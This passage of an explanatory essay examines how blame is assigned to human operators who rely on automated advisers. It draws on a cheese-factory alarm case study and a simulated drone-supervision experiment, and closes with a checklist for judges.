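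An operator who always follows the adviser can score 0 on one measure of responsibility and 1 on the other for the same accident. The first measures how much the operator's choice was independent of the adviser, and the second measures how much that choice affected the outcome. Anyone who tells a court that the operator had "zero causal responsibility" should explain which measure they used.

### The dairy control room

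*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the measure to a cheese factory in Israel. The factory stores milk in 30 containers, each with a sensor that alerts the control room when the container is empty. The operator then presses a button to flush the container with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports that a container is empty when it still holds milk. If the operator presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk, and about five minutes later the production line starts making a green product.

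Each container produces about 4.8 true alerts a day, so there are roughly 3,900 true alerts for every false one. Operators thought they had about a 90% chance of remembering correctly whether a container was empty. Even when an operator believes a container still has milk in it, the chance that the alert is false is only about 0.22%.

Wrongly flushing a container costs 5,040 shekels on average. Going to look when the container really is empty delays production by 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels. For an operator who suspects a false alert, the expected costs are

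- flushing the container: 0.0022 × 5,040 ≈ 11 shekels;
- going to look: 0.9978 × 750 ≈ 748 shekels.

The best policy is therefore to press the button after every alert. The alert then fully determines what the operator does, so the operator's score is zero. This score is for an ideal operator and is calculated from the costs and probabilities, because Douer and colleagues did not record how the factory's operators behaved.

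Five members of staff then judged three invented incidents. In the first, an operator flushed a full container during a busy morning, at a cost of 10,000 shekels. The shift supervisor had filled it half an hour earlier but was away from the control room. The control-room operator on the panel thought the operator in the incident had acted mostly correctly and had little responsibility. The shift supervisor on the panel held the operator fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar answers.

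The supervisor reasoned that the operator could have called him. The operator could indeed have found out this way, because the supervisor knew he had just filled the container, and a container usually lasts four hours. But the operator would have had to call after every alert, about 144 times a day. Even if each call were certain to expose a false alert, it would save only about 1.30 shekels on average (5,040 / 3,900). The factory could provide the same information much more cheaply by displaying the time of the last filling beside the alert.

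In the second incident, the container held less milk, the loss was 2,000 shekels and the alert seemed more plausible. Three of the four people who had blamed the operator now assigned only partial responsibility. This looks like outcome bias, but the loss and the plausibility of the alert both changed, so the comparison cannot show which mattered.

In the third incident, an operator suspected a false alert and went to check, but the alert was correct and the delay cost 750 shekels. Most of the staff approved of the check, yet the supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker still held the operator responsible for the loss. So an operator at this factory could be held responsible for checking a correct alert as well as for trusting a false one.

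Douer and colleagues compare these answers to the "fundamental attribution error", the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. They call the answers anecdotal because there were only five respondents. The respondents may also have been thinking of role responsibility, since pressing the button was the operator's job even if the alert left no real decision to make. In that case, their answers did not contradict the score of zero.

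### How responsible the operator feels

Operators can also misjudge their own responsibility. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. In each situation, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classified as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could select six, four, two or one of the actions.

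In the first nine situations, the remaining actions always included the correct one. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, regardless of the participant's group. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

People who could select only one action felt less responsible than the other three groups. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference to how responsible people felt. The group with one action also made faster and more accurate decisions in the first nine situations, so the restriction improved safety but weakened people's sense of responsibility.

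None of the participants could have prevented the final crash, yet the groups differed in how responsible they felt. An operator who says "it was my fault" after an accident may be reacting to the number of buttons on the panel, so an investigator should find out whether any of the buttons would have helped. Feeling no responsibility does not excuse an operator either, because the operator may have ignored a duty.

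The participants were not expert overseers, and nothing real was at stake, so professional operators might react differently. The results still suggest that a company could leave a second, useless option on the screen to make operators feel responsible for a decision they cannot really influence. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices", which they do not think should count as human oversight under the EU AI Act.

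### A checklist for attributing blame

Before blaming an operator, a judge should:

1. Replace "lost situation awareness" with a statement of which fact the operator did not know, at what time, and what evidence shows this apart from the accident itself.
2. Ask whether the same conduct would have been careless if no harm had followed.
3. Specify whether "responsible" means that the task was the operator's job, that the operator's action made a difference, or that the operator deserves blame.
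4. If the operator could no longer prevent the harm at the end, identify the earlier choice that deserves blame and what the operator could have foreseen when making it.
5. Apply the same tests to designers, managers and manufacturers, whose mistakes also look more obvious in hindsight.
6. Treat the operator's feelings of guilt or innocence as no substitute for evidence of what they knew and could have done.
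7. Leave a question open if the evidence fits both an innocent and a blameworthy explanation.
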